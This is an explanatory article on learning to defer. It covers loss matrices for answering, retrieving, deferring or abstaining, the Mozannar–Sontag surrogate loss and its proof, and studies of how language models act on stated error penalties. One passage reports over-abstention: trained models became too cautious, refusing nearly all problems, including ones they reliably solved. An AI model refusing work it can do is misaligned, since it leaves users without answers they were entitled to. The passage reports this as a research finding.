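# Learning to defer as cost-sensitive routing: choosing between answering, retrieving, deferring and abstaining

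## Four possible actions and a table of their losses

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a system to decide, for each case, whether to answer or pass the case to an expert. In the original work, the expert was a person, such as a radiologist or a content moderator. In language-model systems, the expert is often a larger and more expensive model, and the system may also look for evidence before it answers or give no answer.

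Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, introduce the choice with a medical system that is asked "what does this chest X-ray show?" The system can answer immediately, retrieve relevant earlier cases first, defer to a stronger specialist model, or abstain. An immediate answer takes little computation but does the most damage if it is fluent and wrong. Retrieval and deferral take more computation and may still end in a mistake. Abstaining misleads nobody, but the clinician leaves without a reading. The best choice depends on the image, how well the specialist model handles similar images, and how much worse the hospital considers a wrong reading than no reading.

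The *input*, x, is what the system receives, here an image with a question, and the *label*, y, is the correct answer. The *base model* is the model whose answer the system uses when it does not defer, and the *expert* is whoever receives a deferred case. The system's possible *actions* are to answer, retrieve, defer or abstain, and the *router* is the rule that maps each input to one of them. Some papers call the router a "controller" or "policy". When the only actions are answering and deferring, the function that decides whether to defer is called the *rejector*.

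### From refusing a case to passing it on

The oldest version of the problem has two actions, answer and abstain. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) attributes the cost-based form of this problem to Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition. In the simplest setting, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and a refusal has a constant loss c between 0 and 1. The system should then answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.1, that threshold is 90%. Selective classification, a related line of work, limits how often the system may refuse instead of assigning a loss to each refusal.

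Chow's model doesn't account for who handles a refused case. It assigns the same loss c to every refusal, which is reasonable if refused cases all end the same way, but much less so if they go to a radiologist who reads some kinds of image better than others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained the system with a loss that counted both the model's errors on the cases it kept and the expert's errors on the cases it passed on. Raghu and colleagues (2019) used a simpler method: they trained a classifier without regard to the expert, estimated the uncertainty of each, and deferred whenever the classifier was less certain than the expert.

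In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) kept the framework of Madras and colleagues but objected to the method, which in their view did not let the model adapt to its expert and needed an estimate of the expert's uncertainty. Their system has a classifier h and a rejector r, a pairing taken from work on rejection by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016). If r(x) = 0, the classifier predicts, and the loss depends on its prediction and the label. If r(x) = 1, the expert predicts, and the loss depends on the expert's prediction m. The expert may have information the model lacks, such as patient records that privacy rules keep out of the training data. Mozannar and Sontag assume only that the designer has samples of the expert's past decisions or of the losses from deferring. They had in mind content moderation, where an algorithm removes the obvious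 cases and people screen the rest, and triage of chest X-rays for radiologists.

Minimising the average cost of such a system directly is computationally hard. A small change in the model's parameters usually changes no predictions, and when it does change one, the cost jumps, so training has no slope to follow. The standard remedy is to train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the true loss. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions, with unlimited data, yields the same decisions as minimising the true loss. Researchers often treat consistency as a minimum requirement, but it does not guarantee those decisions in a real system, which has a restricted family of functions and a finite training set.

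The same choice appears under several names in work on language models. Some systems decide whether to retrieve documents before answering. Others, called cascades, try a cheap model first and move to a more expensive one when the first model's confidence appears low. Jiang and colleagues treat all of these as maps from inputs to actions, which differ, on their account, in the actions available and the surrogate loss used for training. This makes it possible to put all four actions in one table and measure their losses on the same scale.

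### The loss matrix

That table is the *loss matrix*. It has one row per input and one column per action, and each entry is the loss the action would incur on that input. Jiang and colleagues compute the entries in their main tests as

loss = (1 − correct) + semantic risk + 0.05 × operating cost.

*Correct* is 1 if the action ends in an answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise. *Semantic risk* is 0 if the evidence supports the answer's claim, 0.5 if nobody could verify the claim, and 1 if the evidence contradicts it. *Operating cost* is 1.0 for answering, 2.0 for retrieving, 2.3 for deferring and 0 for abstaining. The table includes no human experts. In the image and logic tests, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters answers and retrieves, and the "expert" is a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

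Abstaining counts as incorrect, carries no risk and costs nothing to run, so its loss is always 1.0. The other three columns depend on how the answer turns out:

| Outcome | Answer | Retrieve | Defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right and grounded | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.115 |
| Right but unverifiable | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.615 |
| Wrong and unverifiable | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.615 |
| Wrong and contradicted | 2.05 | 2.10 | 2.115 |

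Suppose the base model misreads the X-ray in a way the image plainly contradicts, retrieving earlier cases does not help, and the specialist model gets it right. The losses for that input are then 2.05 for answering, 2.10 for retrieving, 0.115 for deferring and 1.00 for abstaining. Filling in this row requires running the first three actions on the same input and grading each result, which is possible on a benchmark with known labels but not for a new patient in a hospital. The matrix therefore serves as training and test data, and the router has to predict from the input alone which action will have the smallest loss.

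The table gives computation very little weight. Deferring adds only 0.065 to the loss of answering, while turning a contradicted error into a grounded right answer reduces the loss by 2.0, about thirty times as much. Semantic risk, however, can outweigh correctness. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and invented image content, the base model is right on 66.85% of questions, yet answering every question gives an average loss of 1.085, compared with 1.000 for abstaining on every question. The 1.085 consists of 0.33 for errors, 0.70 for semantic risk and 0.05 for operation. Even if every wrong answer carried the maximum risk of 1, wrong answers would account for only 0.33 of the 0.70. Right answers must account for the rest, with an average risk of more than 0.5 each.

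Those risk grades come from another vision-language model, InternVL2.5-8B, which checks the most specific visual claim in each answer against the image. The averages could mean that the base model often reached the right label through a false or unsupported claim, or that the judge model was often mistaken. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a different judge could change the matrix. For FOLIO, a small benchmark of logic problems, they instead assigned a risk of 0.5 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one.

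### The rule a perfect router would follow

The outcome of an answer is uncertain in advance, so the best a router can do is compare average losses. For each input x, the *Bayes-optimal rule* picks the action a with the lowest expected loss E[ℓ(x, a) | x], where ℓ is the loss and the expectation is over everything still uncertain given x. "Bayes" means that the rule uses the true probabilities. No real router has these, so training tries to approximate the rule.

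The arithmetic is easy to follow if every right answer is grounded and every wrong one contradicted. An action that is right with probability p and has operating cost k then has an expected loss of 2(1 − p) + 0.05k. Four invented inputs show each action winning once:

| Chance of being right (answer / retrieve / defer) | Answer | Retrieve | Defer | Abstain | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
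| 96% / 97% / 98% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.155 | 1.00 | answer |
| 55% / 75% / 70% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.715 | 1.00 | retrieve |
| 60% / 70% / 80% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.515 | 1.00 | defer |
| 40% / 42% / 45% | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.215 | 1.00 | abstain |

In the first row, the expert is two percentage points more accurate than the base model, but the router should still keep the case. The extra accuracy reduces the expected loss by 0.04, while deferring adds 0.065, so the expert would need an advantage of 3.25 points to break even. In the last row, the expert is again the most accurate of the three, but the router should abstain.

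Chow's rule is the special case in which the router can only answer or abstain, semantic risk and operating cost are ignored, and abstaining has a loss of c. Answering then has an expected loss of 1 − p, so it beats abstaining when p is above 1 − c. Jiang and colleagues recover this case by setting the semantic risk of abstaining to c. This works only if abstaining is exempt from the penalty for being incorrect. Otherwise its loss would be 1 + c, which is more than the loss of 1 for a wrong answer, and no router should ever choose it.

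Two-way deferral comes out of the same table with different columns removed. Keep answering and deferring, and charge 1 for an error by whoever makes the prediction. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the optimal classifier picks the most probable label, as it would if no expert existed, and that the optimal rejector defers when

max over y of P(y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x),

that is, when the expert's chance of being right on this input is at least as high as the model's. If the model is 80% likely to be right and the radiologist 90%, the system should defer. Add a consultation fee of 0.15 and the expected losses become 0.20 for answering and 0.25 for deferring, so it should keep the case. If the cost of deferring is one constant for all inputs, the problem turns back into Chow's.

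The two rules can lead to very different decisions for the same model, because the deferral rule also takes the expert's accuracy into account. Under Chow's rule, a model with 95% confidence answers if the loss for abstaining is above 0.05, and a model with 40% confidence abstains unless that loss is very high. Under the deferral rule, the 95% model should defer a case that the expert gets right 99% of the time, and the 40% model should answer one that the expert gets right only 30% of the time.

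### What the price of abstaining does

The price of a refusal sets the boundary between answering and abstaining as much as the model's accuracy does. Write L_r for the loss of a right answer, L_w for the loss of a wrong one and L_a for the loss of abstaining. Answering is worthwhile as long as the chance of error stays below (L_a − L_r) / (L_w − L_r). With L_r = 0.05 and L_w = 2.05, as above, the required chance of being right moves like this:

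| Loss from abstaining | Answer only if the chance of being right is at least |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 77.5% |
| 1.00 | 52.5% |
| 1.50 | 27.5% |
| 2.05 or more | always answer |

A base model that is right 60% of the time on some kind of question should abstain on all such questions if the loss for abstaining is 0.50, and answer them all if it is 1.00. Jiang and colleagues use 1.00, which is fairly lenient towards guessing. On FOLIO, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1.55, the required chance of being right falls to 36.7%. FOLIO has three possible labels, so a random guess is right about a third of the time, just below that threshold.

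The loss from an error can also vary by question. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 15,000 questions its own error penalty L, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a slip in practice algebra. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and a needless refusal loses C, which reflects the follow-up work it causes. For a question that has an answer, the optimal rule is to give one when p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L). If L = 10 and refusals carry no penalty, the model needs to be at least 91% likely to be right. This threshold falls to 73% at C = 2, the benchmark's main setting, and to 18% at C = 8. Lei and colleagues also rescored the same responses from 20 language models using different values of C. The models' ranking held roughly steady for C between 0.5 and 4 and began to change noticeably at 8.

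### Why the model does not simply read the price

A designer could write these losses into the prompt and let the base model choose when to abstain. If that worked, it would replace much of what the router does.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told ten models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose λ points. They varied λ up to 100. A model that maximises its expected score answers only when its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 100. The models hardly changed their behaviour as λ rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that most of them usually get wrong, they still answered almost everything. At penalties of 10 and above, their decisions matched the rule, given their stated confidence, between 12% and 62% of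 the time. Also telling them to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence with a line of arithmetic, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. Utility, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose for all ten models. It rose from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini and from −0.69 to almost zero for GPT-5-nano. Although the rule was correct, no model got above zero, the score for never answering, because the stated confidences on this exam were far too high.

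These were mostly small or mid-sized models from 2025, and larger ones do somewhat better. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, summarises two other studies. In one, by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. The other, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), gave models the option to abstain on 1,000 four-choice questions and found that confidence predicts abstention and, in one model, causes it. Large models also abstained more at higher stated thresholds, but not at the right point. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure. Internal confidence therefore does affect abstention, and the main weakness is in converting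 a stated threshold into a matching cut-off.

Moon's own experiment isolates that step in twelve checkpoints of small open models. Adding one line that told the model to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Even when Moon supplied the probability that the candidate answer was correct, so that the model only had to compare two numbers, responsiveness was 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

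Training changes behaviour more than prompting does, but training with a fixed penalty builds that penalty into the model's behaviour. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model whose reward included no penalty for needless refusals became much too cautious, and that adding the penalty reversed this. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems made a model answer almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the penalty for a wrong answer. The base model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, which makes the break-even penalty 2.34. After training at penalties below 2.34, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A Bayes-optimal router would still have answered those problems at the higher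 penalty.

The obvious next step is to vary the penalty for errors during training, so that the model learns to take it into account. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried this on a 14-billion-parameter model and got inconclusive results. One difficulty they identify is that their reinforcement learning method compares several sampled responses to the same question. If all of them are answers, a higher penalty lowers every reward by the same amount under their scoring rule, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A separate scorer, which they trained to judge whether a finished answer was right, did better. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter built on the original model's calibrated confidence released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0%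 of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, the scorer too did worse than always abstaining.

The most encouraging evidence for training comes from *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026). It gave six small models binary decisions, such as whether to offer support to a student who may drop out, and specified the loss from acting needlessly (c_FP) and from failing to act when needed (c_FN). Acting is right when the probability of the event is at least c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). When the untrained models were asked for an immediate decision, their decisions were inconsistent with the probabilities they gave in a quarter to a half of cases. Writing out their reasoning first reduced this rate to between 5% and 8% for the three best models. Fine-tuning on worked examples reduced it to below 2% for the same three, as long as the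 payoffs were presented in a form used in training.

Much of that skill carried over to new subject areas, but less of it carried over to new ways of describing the payoffs, such as a bet instead of an insurance premium. With these new descriptions, some of the fine-tuned models did worse than their original versions did with step-by-step reasoning. Moon found a similar weakness. A model he fine-tuned at stated thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds fixed this, so that the model answered more questions at the lower threshold. When asked to keep the reply short, both versions went back to answering more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 75%.

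So models can learn to act on a stated cost, at least in simple binary decisions. But in a harder version of the task, where some prompts left out one of the costs, Yamin and colleagues got the most accurate results for five of the six models by dividing the work. One fine-tuned model checked whether the prompt gave both costs and sent only the complete cases to a second model for the decision. An external rule also lets a designer adjust the cut-off exactly by changing the cost, without retraining the model or depending on how the prompt is phrased. The rule still needs good estimates. Moon's external threshold was calibrated on TriviaQA, and when it was applied at 75% to a different set of questions, it did worse than offering the model the words "I abstain".

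In all of these experiments, a model weighs its own chance of being right. Deferral also requires comparing that with the expert's chance of being right on the same input. A prompt can state what the expert charges, but a system can learn how well a particular radiologist or larger model does on a given kind of image only from records of that expert's past decisions.

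## The Mozannar–Sontag surrogate loss

Mozannar and Sontag train a single network to both classify and defer, using examples that each contain an input x, its correct label y and the expert's prediction m. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) credit Mozannar and Sontag with the first consistent surrogate loss for this problem. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) still call this loss the dominant way to train a classifier and a rejector in one stage, although they argue for replacing it.

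### Deferral as one more label

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri had trained the classifier and the rejector as two separate functions, with a surrogate that is consistent when there are two labels. In 2019 Ni and colleagues showed that surrogates of this kind cannot be consistent when there are more than two labels, and left open whether another kind of surrogate could be.

Mozannar and Sontag solved this by scoring deferral alongside the labels. With K labels, the system has K + 1 choices, since it can answer with any of the K labels or send the case to the expert, which is choice K + 1. On each training example, the designer sets a cost c(i) for answering with label i when the correct label is y. The cost of deferring, c(K + 1), is the cost of the expert's prediction m when the correct label is y, plus any fee. The task is then to learn a rule that picks the choice with the lowest expected cost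 for each input, which researchers had already studied as cost-sensitive classification.

These costs form a loss matrix in which answering takes up K columns, one for each label the classifier might give, because the classifier is still being trained. The matrix of Jiang and colleagues has a single "answer" column, because the base model's answer to each input is already fixed. The Mozannar–Sontag method is a form of *joint training*, in which one loss trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, so the classifier can specialise where the expert is weak.

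Take an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, with three possible labels, a cost of 1 for any error and a fee of 0.15 for the radiologist's time:

| | Pneumonia | Fluid | Clear | Defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost if the radiologist is right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Largest cost minus this cost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Cost if the radiologist is wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Largest cost minus this cost | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

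The second and fourth rows give each choice's *cost margin*, the amount it saves compared with the worst choice on that example. The surrogate uses these margins as training weights.

### The general surrogate

The network produces one score g_i for each of the K + 1 choices. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(g_i) / (exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_{K+1})).

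The surrogate loss on one example is then a sum over all the choices:

loss = Σ_i (max_j c(j) − c(i)) × (−log p_i).

The factor −log p_i is zero when p_i is 1 and grows without limit as p_i approaches 0, so reducing it means raising p_i, the softmax score of choice i. The cost margin multiplies this factor, so lower-cost choices get more weight in the loss, and the highest-cost choice, whose margin is 0, gets none. Because the softmax scores add up to 1, raising one lowers the total of the others.

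Subtracting each cost from the largest cost for the same example gives weights that are never negative and are largest for the best choice. Adding the same amount to every cost for an example leaves its weights unchanged, while doubling every cost doubles the example's influence. An example on which all choices cost the same has no effect on training. If there is no expert and every error costs 1, the correct label has a weight of 1 and all the others 0, so the loss reduces to −log p_y, the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

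In the fourth row of the table, the radiologist is wrong and the fee makes deferral the highest-cost choice, so even the two wrong labels receive a small positive weight. This does not change which choice scores highest at the optimum, but it brings the scores closer together. Mao and colleagues describe a variant, from an earlier paper led by Mao, that gives wrong labels no weight. It scales the cost of deferring, c, to lie between 0 and 1 and uses the loss −log p_y − (1 − c) log p_defer.

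The general formula does not require the choices to be labels. Jiang and colleagues apply the same weights to their four actions by copying each training row once per action.

### Why the top score marks the cheapest choice

Mozannar and Sontag prove that this surrogate is consistent, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Fix one input x. Consistency allows unrestricted functions, which can take any values at x regardless of their values elsewhere, so it is enough to find the scores that minimise the expected loss at x. The costs are still random at this point, because the same X-ray may come with different correct labels and different readings by the radiologist. Write w_i for the expected cost margin of choice i,

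w_i = E[max_j c(j) − c(i) | x],

and W for the sum of all the w_i. The expected loss at x is −Σ_i w_i log p_i.

Now differentiate with respect to one score, g_k. The derivative of −log p_i is p_k − 1 if i = k, and p_k otherwise. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

W p_k − w_k.

Setting this to zero for every k gives the optimum:

p_k = w_k / W.

Each softmax score is proportional to the expected cost margin of its choice. This point really is a minimum, because −log p_i equals log Σ_k exp(g_k) − g_i, which is a convex function of the scores, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex. (If some w_k is 0, the loss only approaches its minimum, as g_k falls without limit. If W is 0, all choices always cost the same and any of them will do.)

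The last step is to write out the margin as

w_k = E[max_j c(j) | x] − E[c(k) | x].

The term E[max_j c(j) | x] is the same for every choice, so the choice with the largest w_k, and hence the top softmax score, has the smallest expected cost. Picking the choice with the top softmax score is therefore Bayes-optimal.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) show in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that any consistent loss for ordinary classification can replace −log p_i. They also show that, with K classes and costs of at most M, a rule whose expected surrogate loss is within ε of the minimum has an expected cost within √(16MKε) of the best possible. This guarantee is weak. For ten classes and costs up to 1, guaranteeing an expected cost within 0.1 of the best requires a surrogate loss within about 0.00006 of its minimum. A consistent loss may therefore still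 give an inaccurate rule after a normal training run, although the bound covers the worst case and real networks may do much better.

### When every error costs the same

Most of Mozannar and Sontag's analysis concerns the case where a wrong prediction costs 1, whoever makes it, and a right one costs nothing. At least one label is always wrong, so the largest cost in every row is 1. The cost margin is then 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. The correct label is always a right choice, and deferral is one only when m = y. Everything else drops out of the sum:

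loss = −log p_y − [m = y] log p_defer,

where the bracket is 1 if the expert is right and 0 if not. This is ordinary cross-entropy on the correct label, plus a deferral term that is active only on examples the expert gets right. Only the expert's being right or wrong matters, so the training data need no record of which wrong label the expert gave. In code, the change amounts to one more output unit on an existing classifier and a few new lines in the loss function.

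The optimum follows from the proof above. The expected margin of label i is its probability P(Y = i | x), and the expected margin of deferral is the expert's chance of being right, which can be written q. The label probabilities add up to 1, so W = 1 + q, and

p_i = P(Y = i | x) / (1 + q), p_defer = q / (1 + q).

The system defers when p_defer is at least as large as every p_i, which happens when q is at least as large as the highest label probability. This is the optimal deferral rule for two actions.

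Suppose the three labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on some input. If the expert is right 60% of the time on such inputs, every number is divided by 1.6, and if the expert is right 45% of the time, by 1.45.

| | Label A | Label B | Label C | Defer | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert right 60% of the time | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.375 | defer |
| Expert right 45% of the time | 0.345 | 0.207 | 0.138 | 0.310 | answer A |

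Deferring to the better expert lowers the chance of an error from 50% to 40%, while deferring to the worse one would raise it to 55%.

The expert's estimated accuracy is the deferral score divided by 1 minus the score, so the deferral score of 0.375 implies an accuracy of 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that even a perfect expert should get a deferral score of only 0.5, and that trained networks often produce higher scores, which imply an accuracy above 100%.

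The effect of a single example is easiest to see at the start of training, when all four softmax scores are 0.25. If the expert is wrong, the derivative pushes the correct label up by 0.75 and the other three choices, including deferral, down by 0.25 each. If the expert is right, it pushes the correct label and deferral up by 0.5 each and the two wrong labels down by 0.5 each. The correct label therefore gets a weaker push when the expert is right, although Montreuil and colleagues note that such an example counts double in the overall gradient because it has two active terms instead of one. The two terms also compete, because p_y and p_defer cannot add up to more than 1. The loss on an example the expert gets right is therefore at least 2 log 2, about 1.39, reached when both scores are 0.5.

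### The reweighting parameter

As a result, the network pays a penalty for failing to fit the label even on an input it would defer anyway. Mozannar and Sontag offer a way to reduce that penalty, a parameter α that multiplies −log p_y on the examples the expert gets right:

loss = −(α[m = y] + [m ≠ y]) log p_y − [m = y] log p_defer.

With α = 1, this is the original loss. With α below 1, training gives less weight to classifying examples the expert gets right and relatively more to those the expert gets wrong. With α = 0, the classifier learns to predict labels only from examples the expert gets wrong.

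Mozannar and Sontag motivate this with a population made up of two groups. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. The classifier is linear, so it can separate the labels in the smaller group but not in the larger one. If it is trained on both groups, it probably fits neither well. If it is trained only on the smaller group, it classifies that group correctly, and a rejector that separates the groups sends the larger one to the expert. In a simulation of this kind with Gaussian data, α = 0 beat the baselines, while α = 0.5 and α = 1 did no better than training the classifier without regard to the expert.

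The consistency proof covers only α = 1. Repeating the derivation with α in place shows what goes wrong. The expected weight of label i becomes

P(Y = i, expert wrong | x) + α P(Y = i, expert right | x),

while the weight of deferral is still q. Return to the input with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the expert who is right 45% of the time, and assume that this accuracy is the same whichever label is correct. With α = 0.5, the weight of label A falls from 0.5 to 0.3875, which is below the deferral weight of 0.45. The system defers, and the chance of an error rises from 50% to 55%. On this input it would defer to any expert who is right at least 40% of the time, when the correct threshold is 50%. No amount of extra data would correct this, because the mistake is in the target of the training.

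Mozannar and Sontag tune α as a hyperparameter. Retraining from scratch for every value takes a lot of compute, so they suggest training on about 80% of the data with α = 1, fine-tuning on the rest with each of a range of values from 0 to 10, and keeping the value that gives the best combined accuracy on a validation set. At the same time, they tune a threshold τ and defer only when the deferral score g_defer exceeds the best label score by at least τ. The threshold can offset some of the bias from α, but a single threshold for all inputs cannot in general restore the optimal rule, because the size of the bias depends on q.

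### Tests with simulated experts

The main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats and horses. Mozannar and Sontag simulated ten experts. Expert k is always right on images from the first k classes and guesses uniformly among all ten classes on the rest, so Expert 5 is right on 55% of images overall.

The classifier is a 28-layer image network of a type called WideResNet, with eleven outputs in place of ten. Well-tuned versions reach 96.2% on this task. Mozannar and Sontag deliberately used a weaker one, smaller and without data augmentation, which scores 90.47% by itself and leaves more room for an expert to help. They compared their loss with three alternatives:

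- *Comparing confidences* is the method of Raghu and colleagues, with one network to classify and another to predict whether the expert will be right.
- The *learned oracle* trains a rejector to recognise images from the first k classes and defers all of them.
- The *mixture-of-experts loss* extends the loss from *Predict Responsibly* to more than two labels.

The combined accuracy of system and expert, in per cent, was as follows for five of the ten experts:

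| Classes the expert knows | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Comparing confidences | Learned oracle | Mixture of experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.92 | 90.41 | 90.47 | 89.54 | 90.40 |
| 3 | 91.94 | 91.47 | 90.71 | 89.48 | 90.40 |
| 5 | 93.66 | 93.40 | 92.52 | 90.64 | 90.40 |
| 7 | 97.11 | 96.49 | 95.50 | 95.28 | 90.40 |
| 9 | 99.00 | 97.70 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 95.09 |

Mozannar and Sontag report an average gain of about 1 point over comparing confidences and almost 2 over the learned oracle. The 1-point gain is for α = 0.5, the version without a consistency proof. The consistent version, with α = 1, beats comparing confidences by only about 0.45 points on average over all ten experts, and it does slightly worse for experts 1, 8 and 9. The table of accuracies has no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

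The simulated experts also suit α = 0.5 unusually well. Deferring is never a mistake on an image from a class the expert knows, and the expert is so inaccurate on other images that even a biased rule will rarely defer. An expert who is moderately good at everything, like the one in the 45% example, would reveal the bias more clearly. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that a low α helps with this kind of expert.

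The evidence for the consistent version is better on CIFAR-100. The simulated experts were right 94% of the time on the classes they knew. With α = 1, the system beat the method of comparing confidences by an average of 1.6 points for experts who knew 30 to 90 of the 100 classes. Outside that range, the two methods performed about the same.

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's gain over comparing confidences was largest when the training data was cut. With expert 5 and only 2,000 training images, the surrogate with α = 1 reached 70.12% accuracy, against 62.33% for comparing confidences. The surrogate's system kept 36% of the images and was right on 72% of those, while the system that compared confidences kept 73% and was right on 59%. These figures imply that the expert was right on roughly 70% of the deferred images under both methods, so nearly all of the difference comes from how many images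 each system kept.

With all 50,000 training images, the surrogate's system and the one that compares confidences each kept a little over 70% of images. The surrogate's classifier was right on 95.4% of the images it kept, compared with 92.5% for the other classifier. But the expert was less accurate on the images the surrogate's system deferred, at 88.8% against 92.8%, which cancelled part of the gain. As the training set grew, the surrogate's system kept more images, as it should when its classifier improves. The system that compares confidences kept between 66% and 75% throughout, so its share hardly changed with the accuracy of its classifier.

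### Where the gain comes from

Comparing confidences is also consistent, so the surrogate loss's advantage over it must come from limited data or limited models.

Mozannar and Sontag's main explanation is that their method needs less data because it trains one network, while the baseline trains two. The results with 2,000 images fit this. However, they saw identical results when they gave the deferral score its own network and kept the joint loss. Sharing a network made no difference, at least in that comparison, which suggests that the shared softmax matters more because it forces the system to weigh the classifier against the expert during training. Overconfidence may also have contributed, though they did not test this on CIFAR-10. A classifier fitted to very few images tends to be overconfident on new ones, so a system that compares raw confidences would defer too few cases. Recalibrating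 the classifier's confidence might then have closed part of the gap.

The advantage over the learned oracle has a simpler explanation. Deferring every image from the first k classes would be ideal if the rejector could recognise them perfectly, but the learned oracle's rejector makes mistakes and ignores the classifier's confidence. If an image looks only somewhat like a class the expert knows, and the classifier can identify it easily, answering is the better choice.

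Joint training should also help more when the classifier is weak. For two labels, Charusaie and colleagues bound its advantage over training the classifier first and the rejector afterwards. Their bounds use the VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern a family of functions can fit. In the worst case over data and experts, the advantage is at least 1 / (d_H + 1) and, with the best choice of function families, at most d_R / d_H, where d_H and d_R are the VC dimensions of the classifier and the rejector. If d_H is 100 and d_R is 10, the advantage is between about 1 and 10 percentage points, and it shrinks as the classifier becomes richer. They saw the same trend on CIFAR-10 as they enlarged a small network. They also found that training in stages did better when the expert had labelled only a small part of the data, because the classifier could still learn from the rest.

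Later results from the same group are consistent with this. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with expert 5 using a simple three-layer network. The surrogate, with α tuned, reached 78.5%, and comparing confidences reached 62.1%. That gap is more than 16 points, compared with about 1 for the much larger WideResNet. On nine tasks with human annotations, most of which used pretrained networks, the advantage disappeared. Comparing confidences did better on six, the surrogate did better on two, and they tied on one, with most differences under 2 points. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the comparison of confidences first, and moving to a joint loss if the classifier needs to adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses.

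### The mixture-of-experts loss

The loss from *Predict Responsibly* takes a more direct route. A separate function gives the probability of deferring, and the loss is an average of the classifier's loss and the expert's loss, weighted by that probability. In Mozannar and Sontag's version for several labels,

loss = (−log s_y) × P(keep) + [m ≠ y] × P(defer),

where s is a softmax over the K labels only. This looks like the true cost of the system with smooth parts substituted in. It is nevertheless inconsistent, and the reason is that it measures the classifier and the expert on different scales.

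For a fixed input x, the best label scores are the true label probabilities, s_i = P(Y = i | x), whatever the probability of deferring. The expected loss from keeping the case is then the entropy of the labels, −Σ_i P(Y = i | x) log P(Y = i | x), and the expected loss from deferring is the expert's chance of error. Minimizing the total loss puts all the weight on the smaller of the two, so the system defers when the entropy is at least as large as the expert's chance of error. It should instead compare the expert's chance of error with the classifier's own.

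For the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 with natural logarithms. An expert's error rate cannot exceed 1, so the system would defer this input even to an expert who is always wrong. The effect is milder when the classifier is confident. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39, so the system would still defer to an expert with a 35% chance of error when the classifier's chance of error is 10%.

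In the CIFAR-10 experiment, though, the mixture-of-experts system deferred too little. For experts 1 to 7 it almost never deferred, and its accuracy stayed at 90.40%, close to that of the classifier alone. For experts 8 and 9 it deferred sensibly about halfway through training but had stopped altogether by the end. Mozannar and Sontag list this under consistency, but the mechanism they describe is overfitting. By the end of training the network had fitted its training images perfectly, so the classifier's loss on them was close to zero. The expert's loss on the same images stayed at about 0 for each right prediction and log 10, or 2.3, for each wrong one. On the training set, never deferring therefore looked like the best policy. This would happen even with a consistent loss for the rejector, if the rejector learned from the same training errors. One remedy they suggest, training the classifier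 and the rejector on separate data, also targets overfitting.

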